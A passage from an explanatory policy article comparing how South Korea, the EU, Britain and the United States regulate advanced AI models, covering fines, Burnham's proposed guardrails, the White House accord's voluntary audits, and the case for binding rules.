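| Fine | Up to 30 million won | None | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros |
| Block | Can suspend a service | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

### Britain's regulators and the four guardrails

In the United Kingdom, each regulator uses the powers it already has. If a hiring tool discriminates, the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate the discrimination, and the Information Commissioner can investigate the use of personal data and impose large fines. But neither is responsible for testing the general model underneath the tool, which might also affect decisions about loans, insurance and housing.

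The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and that this leaves people without redress. It wanted a new regulator, strong sanctions and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The new regulator would have to compete with existing ones for engineers, who are scarce and expensive. But one team that tested models for all the regulators would need fewer engineers than a separate team in each.

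On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four guardrails for the most advanced models. The first, according to the Prime Minister's Office, is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The others are that developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public, that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks, and that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

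Together, the guardrails would let governments get information and carry out some form of inspection. They don't mention fines or a power to block a release. So far they are a British proposal to other countries, not British law. Burnham hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" when the United Kingdom leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

In the UK, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee can settle disputes between departments but won't inspect companies. The AI Security Institute will do the testing by offering companies independent evaluations of their models, which are voluntary, as in Japan. The institute will also publish proposals for international standards.

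The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would legally require essential services, including hospitals, to report a serious attack within 24 hours. An AI developer whose model an attacker used would have a similar duty only if the guardrails became law.

### The White House accord

The United States relies on promises from the companies. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only machines far cleverer than people, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

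In December 2026 the White House set deadlines for AI companies' safety commitments. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

An outside auditor could be very useful, because it might see training records and test results that deployers never see. However, the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, before anyone has fully defined what the auditors will check. The companies will presumably also pay the auditors. Companies pay for their financial audits too, but the law requires those audits and a public body inspects the auditors' work.

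The public may also learn little about these checks. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of an earlier process for advanced AI remained confidential. Some secrecy is necessary because a published account of how a model finds software flaws could help attackers. But if the audits stay secret too, a bank choosing between two models won't know which developer passed.

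Breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself an offence. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so it might pursue a company that falsely claimed to have been audited, but it might not pursue one that quietly withdrew from its commitment.

### Whether the powers should be binding

The argument for voluntary arrangements is that governments don't yet know what to require. South Korea's threshold, for example, already missed leading models in its first year. Companies may also show more to a tester who can't punish them, and regulators who start with advice can learn from their mistakes before those mistakes cost anyone money. 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has presented South Korea's first year, with its emphasis on guidance over punishment, as a model for other countries. The argument may still be right even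 though AWS sells AI services in South Korea and has an obvious interest in gentle enforcement.

Civil society groups in South Korea object to the delay in fines. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, the government defended the delay by saying it would "prioritise promotion over regulation". The groups have reason to wonder how long that priority will last, because the same ministry both promotes and regulates South Korea's AI industry.

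Voluntary promises are weakest when companies lose business by keeping them. If six developers have agreed to finish their safety tests before releasing a model, and a seventh that signed nothing releases a rival model first, the six lose customers with each week of testing. All six may want every developer to test, yet be unable to keep testing if their rival doesn't. A binding rule would help them by requiring the seventh to test too.

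A binding rule also needs a penalty large enough to deter violations. If a developer saves 5 million dollars by skipping a test, and the regulator would discover this one time in ten, the fine must exceed 50 million dollars to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. The EU's maximum fine can reach that for a large company. South Korea's maximum fine couldn't deter the developer even if the ministry caught it every time, so suspension is the only serious threat there.

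The two approaches can be combined fairly easily. A legislature can safely write into statute the duties to report incidents, let inspectors in and stop a release when the regulator orders it, because these would make as much sense in 2030 as they do now. Thresholds and test methods change quickly, so they belong in notices or standards that experts can revise within weeks. South Korea already does something similar by keeping its threshold for the number of operations in the decree.

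A statute can't supply people who understand the models. An inspector who has never seen a training run will probably end up reading the developer's own summary of it, which the regulator could have requested without an inspection.

Most governments have no authority over the training of the most advanced models. All six companies in the White House accord are American. South Korea or the EU can keep a dangerous model out of its own market, but an attacker elsewhere could still use it against a hospital in Seoul or Madrid. The US government is best placed to stop such a model before its training is finished, but for now it is relying on the companies' promises.
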